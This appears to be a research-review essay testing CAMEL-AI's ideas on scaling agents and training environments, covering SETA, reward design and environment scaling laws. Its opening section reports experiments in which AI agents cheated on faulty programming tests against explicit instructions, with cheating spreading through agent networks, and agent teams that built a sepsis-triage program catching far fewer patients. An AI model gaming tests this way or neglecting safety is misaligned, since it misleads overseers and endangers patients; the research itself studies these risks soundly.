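Three experiments from late 2026, with agents doing practical work, allow a test of CAMEL-AI's belief that large-scale study gives insight into risks.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When their instructions included that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out.

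Seeing another agent cheat had a much stronger effect. Once the team's shared record showed a cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Vaid then placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. No agents cheated on a second problem.

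Vaid kept the networks at 256 agents, so they show how cheating spreads but not whether it spreads further in larger groups. Team size alone made almost no difference in a side experiment that varied it. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. The number of accepted cheats an agent saw mattered much more. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% with none in view to 86% with one and 94% with three. Testing a single agent with a prepared record is enough to reveal this risk, and the large networks add information about how cheating spreads.

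*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a fixed team. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflict, because catching that many cases in the test data costs at least $1,445 per patient. A single agent tended to put safety ahead of cost. When a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, built the program, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two other models.

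Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after one part, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice missed patients and fix the problem. Differences in those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but only 16% on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The behaviours were not randomly assigned, so neither figure establishes a cause. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving everyone a written safety specification closed most of the gap. If responsibility does diffuse, the problem should get worse as teams grow, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary team size.

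*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did use several group sizes. In one of its four settings, 4, 8 or 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Either one agent managed everyone's jobs, or each researcher had their own agent. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

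Participation fell sharply in the larger teams. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever did anything dropped from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16, or from about 2.6 active agents to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so quadrupling the team raised the number of active agents only from 3.3 to 4. Of the three experiments, this one best supports the idea that larger groups can show risks that are not visible in smaller ones. Still, Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for each team size, so some of the decline may come from harder scenarios. The effect of team size also depends on how the team works. Adding a leader told to rank jobs by value improved the Claude teams' results at every size, and teams with 4 or 8 researchers then did better than the single agent.

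## Does training on more environments make better agents?

In its 2025 post, CAMEL-AI argued for training agents in environments because of the weaknesses of prompting. It wrote that early agents depended on carefully written instructions, which gave the model a role, some worked examples and a required output format. Such agents often fail in situations their prompts did not anticipate, and extending them to harder tasks takes expert trial and error. CAMEL-AI proposed training agents on whole tasks with reinforcement learning instead. One of its examples was DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to correct its own reasoning without worked solutions to copy.

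Language models first learn from text that companies can scrape from the internet, but a web page doesn't respond when an agent makes a mistake. CAMEL-AI therefore called environments the missing "data" for agents. Environments also have to supply rewards, which they do through verifiers that check the agent's answers. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLVE* that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, a short program can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without being able to solve one.

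CAMEL-AI invited other developers to join its initiative to build environments. A NeurIPS workshop in December 2025 had the same theme. Its description, *Scaling Environments for Agents (SEA)* (2025), treats environments as something to scale, like model size, data and computation. All this gives a reason to build environments, but no estimate of how much agents should improve as the number of environments grows.

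### How SETA builds its tasks

CAMEL-AI applied the idea in SETA, a system that generates command-line tasks. Li is the last author of the paper, *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, July 2026), and Torr and Ghanem are co-authors.

SETA starts with problems that people have already solved, taken from forums such as Stack Overflow and Ask Ubuntu, data-analysis notebooks on the website Kaggle, and a collection of expert commands. One agent turns each problem into a task outline. Another builds the task inside a container, an isolated space that behaves like a separate computer, and writes the instructions, a reference solution and a set of tests that act as the verifier. For example, a beginner's question about reading dates in Java became a task with a broken program that counts events by month. Fixing the date format stops the program from crashing but leaves each month's number too low by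 one, so the agent has to find a second bug.

Each task must pass two checks. In the no-op test, SETA runs the task's tests before any agent has done anything, and all of them must fail. In the oracle test, it runs the reference solution, and all the tests must then pass.

The oracle test can miss faulty tasks because the same agent writes the solution and the tests. One task was to write a report that included the number of projects archived. The tests required the label "archived_successfully", which wasn't in the instructions, and all five attempts by GPT-5.4 used "successfully_archived" instead. SETA therefore has a separate judge examine any task that agents fail on every attempt. The judge reads the instructions, the tests and records of the attempts, then decides whether the task is hard or faulty. It discarded 94 tasks, around 2%.

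SETA then adjusts the difficulty to suit the model in training. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never completes. If the model succeeds more than half the time, SETA writes a harder version. If it succeeds less often, SETA keeps the difficulty but changes the setting, for example from image-conversion software to a web server. If it never succeeds but passes some tests, SETA writes an easier version. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the easier versions raised the median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%. Making tasks harder was less reliable, as about 40% of the supposedly harder versions did not lower the model's score.

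The reward for an attempt that passes p of n tests is

r = p/n + 0.2 × [p = n]

where the bracket equals 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Passing 7 of 10 tests earns 0.7, and passing all 10 earns 1.2. (The training settings in the appendix give the bonus as 0.5, which would make the full reward 1.5.) With an all-or-nothing reward, only 49% of tasks produced the differences between attempts that training needs. Partial credit raised that share to 86%.

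### SETA's results

Shen and colleagues built 4,567 environments but trained on only 560, citing limited computing power. They left out those that were too hard for the untrained model and sampled the 560 from the rest. Their main test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks written by people.

| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-8B | pass@1 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
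| Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | pass@1 | 40% | 43% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | pass@5 | 54% | 58% |
| CompileBench (building software), Qwen3-8B | pass@4 | 6.7% | 40% |
| CRUST-Bench (translating C to Rust), Qwen3-8B | pass@4 | 15% | 24% |
| QuixBugs (fixing small programs), Qwen3-8B | pass@4 | 7.5% | 15% |

The Qwen3-8B figures for Terminal-Bench are averages over eight runs. The paper's headline result of 12% comes from the best run, 3.3 times the untrained model's best of 3.6%. By either measure, the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. In one example, the trained model set up a web server and passed all eight tests, while the untrained model passed one. The trained model used error messages to identify two standard Linux tools missing from its container, and found ways around them.

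The evidence from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much stronger model, is less conclusive. Training raised both pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, and pass@5, the share of tasks it solves at least once in five attempts. This suggests that the model can now solve some new tasks, because greater consistency alone could raise pass@1 and leave pass@5 unchanged. But the rise in pass@1 amounts to fewer than three tasks, and the trained model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The training also appeared to transfer to CompileBench, where the model went from solving one task to solving six, but that test has only 15 tasks.

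None of the experiments varied the number of environments. The results show that training on these 560 helped, but not whether 280 would have done as well or all 4,567 would do better. Training the same model for the same number of steps on 70, 140, 280 and 560 environments would have been a first test of this.

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) leave the same gap. They generated 3,255 terminal tasks and concluded that simple reinforcement learning works when environments scale, but they only compared models before and after training. Their results also show that success on generated tasks may carry over very little to other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about one more task.

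### Studies that vary the number of environments

Zeng and colleagues ran the comparison that SETA lacks, though on simpler problems. Each of their environments is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or finding an integral, and checks the answers. They trained each of four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, using the same training setup, and tested them on 50 kinds of problem the models had never seen. Every model did better with each larger collection. Since even one environment can supply unlimited problems, the improvement must come from variety rather than the amount of data. However, the models answered in text without using tools, so the result may not hold for agents that act over many steps.

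*DeliveryGym* (2026) has an agent plan a delivery worker's shifts in a simulated city. With training fixed at 2,400 attempts, each added city raised the agent's income far more than each added task within a city. Going from one city map to eight raised income by 61%, while going from 200 possible tasks to 144,000 within one city raised it by 47%. At the upper end of each range, doubling the number of cities from four to eight added 14%, and increasing the number of tasks 45-fold added 11%.

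Larger collections of environments have also brought gains. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. Their average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. But 18.4% is the score of Qwen3-8B with no extra training, so the increase includes the benefit of any training at all. Half of the increase comes from one test, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), a coding agent's score rose from 36.5% with 3,000 environments to 46.4% with 5,577, with no sign of levelling off.

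More environments can also make an agent worse. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained image-based agents on a pool of 200 environments. With the computing budget fixed, performance fluctuated as they added environments, and sometimes fell. One cause was interference, in which learning one environment changes the model's parameters in a way that harms its performance in another. A single model trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower than separate models trained on one environment each. When they replaced the images with text descriptions, the gap was only 1.3%. Training on a subset of 30 environments, chosen to cover many skills with little conflict, could produce better results than training on the full pool.

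### A fitted law for environments

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a scaling law on this axis. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task separately. Their measure of loss is L = −log(p), where p is the share of test tasks solved, and for each quantity D they fitted

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

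where L∞ is the loss that remains however large D becomes. With Qwen3-8B on maths problems that allow the use of Python, the exponent α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25% of the reducible loss, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts. Extra computation does not explain the advantage of environments over tasks, because He and colleagues kept the amount of training nearly constant in both comparisons. The order of the exponents was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject they tried, though the values varied.

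They also used results from models with four and eight billion parameters to choose how to divide a budget four times larger than any in the fit, and predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would solve 51.7% of the test problems. When tested, it solved 51.3%. Spending the same budget mainly on repeated attempts gave 42.9%. This meets the hardest requirement for a scaling law, but only for one subject and one larger budget. The chosen split also called for 500 environments, but the generator could make only 384 distinct kinds, so He and colleagues reused some in different settings.

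The law depends heavily on what counts as an environment. In the maths experiments, a new environment could be the same Python tool with a different rule about whether it remembers earlier commands. Elsewhere, He and colleagues separated new worlds, such as an unfamiliar app or code repository, from new structures within a known world. The exponent was 0.44 for new worlds, 0.28 for new structures, and 0.07 when only the content changed, such as the particular problem to solve.

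*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes new tasks, which set new goals under the same rules, from new environments, which have new rules. By that standard, many of SETA's 4,567 environments may be tasks within one environment, the Linux command line. But their software and files differ, so it is unclear which of He and colleagues' exponents would apply. Doubling the number of SETA's environments would remove 26% of the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.44 but only 5% at 0.07.

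The best way to spend money also depends on what environments and tasks cost, not just on which has the higher exponent. Li and his colleagues put the cost of generating an environment at $4.10 and a task at $0.18, so tasks were the better buy where new structures and new tasks had similar exponents.

Other evidence suggests that one law will not fit every setting. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested scaling laws by predicting results at 10 to 100 times the computation used to fit them. The predictions worked for a rating similar to chess Elo scores but failed for the average reward. In Craftax, a survival game, the best results at each level of computation did not follow a single power law throughout training. The study concludes that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

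### Improvement through training and memory

CAMEL-AI's third axis, evolution, concerns agents that improve through experience. (In SETA, the word refers to rewriting tasks.) Dong and colleagues repeatedly looked for their agent's weaknesses, generated tasks aimed at them and trained it again. Its score on database tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and 38.1% after two. Two rounds are too few to fit a curve, and the researchers did not compare the result with the same amount of further training on ordinary tasks.

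Agents can also improve while the model's parameters stay fixed. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as optimising software or proving theorems, with regular feedback. The average of the best scores so far followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it and β sets the steepness. If β is 1, an agent reaches two-thirds of its ceiling at twice t_mid and three-quarters at three times t_mid. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point on a 100-point scale. Agents that kept working also did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, so extra attempts alone do not explain the improvement.

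This is good evidence of a regularity, but the forecast extends the time by less than a factor of two. Best-so-far scores can only rise, which helps make the curves smooth. Individual tasks often showed long plateaus and sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39, and could give different forecasts over longer periods.

An agent can carry lessons from one task to the next in memory, without any change to its model. The agent in *EnvHarness* (2026) extracts short written skills from past environments and looks them up when fixing software bugs. A set of 300 environments yielded only 15 skills. For the same number of environments, those aimed at the agent's weaknesses produced more helpful skills than ordinary or automatically generated ones. As with training, both the number and the choice of environments mattered.

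None of these studies varied both the number of agents and the number of environments, so the surface in CAMEL-AI's hypothesized graph has not been measured. Separate curves for agents and environments may not be enough to construct it. He and colleagues found that adding tasks brought almost no gain when there were few environments. If agents and environments interact in a similar way, the benefit of adding agents would depend on how many environments they had trained in, and only an experiment that varied both could measure that dependence.
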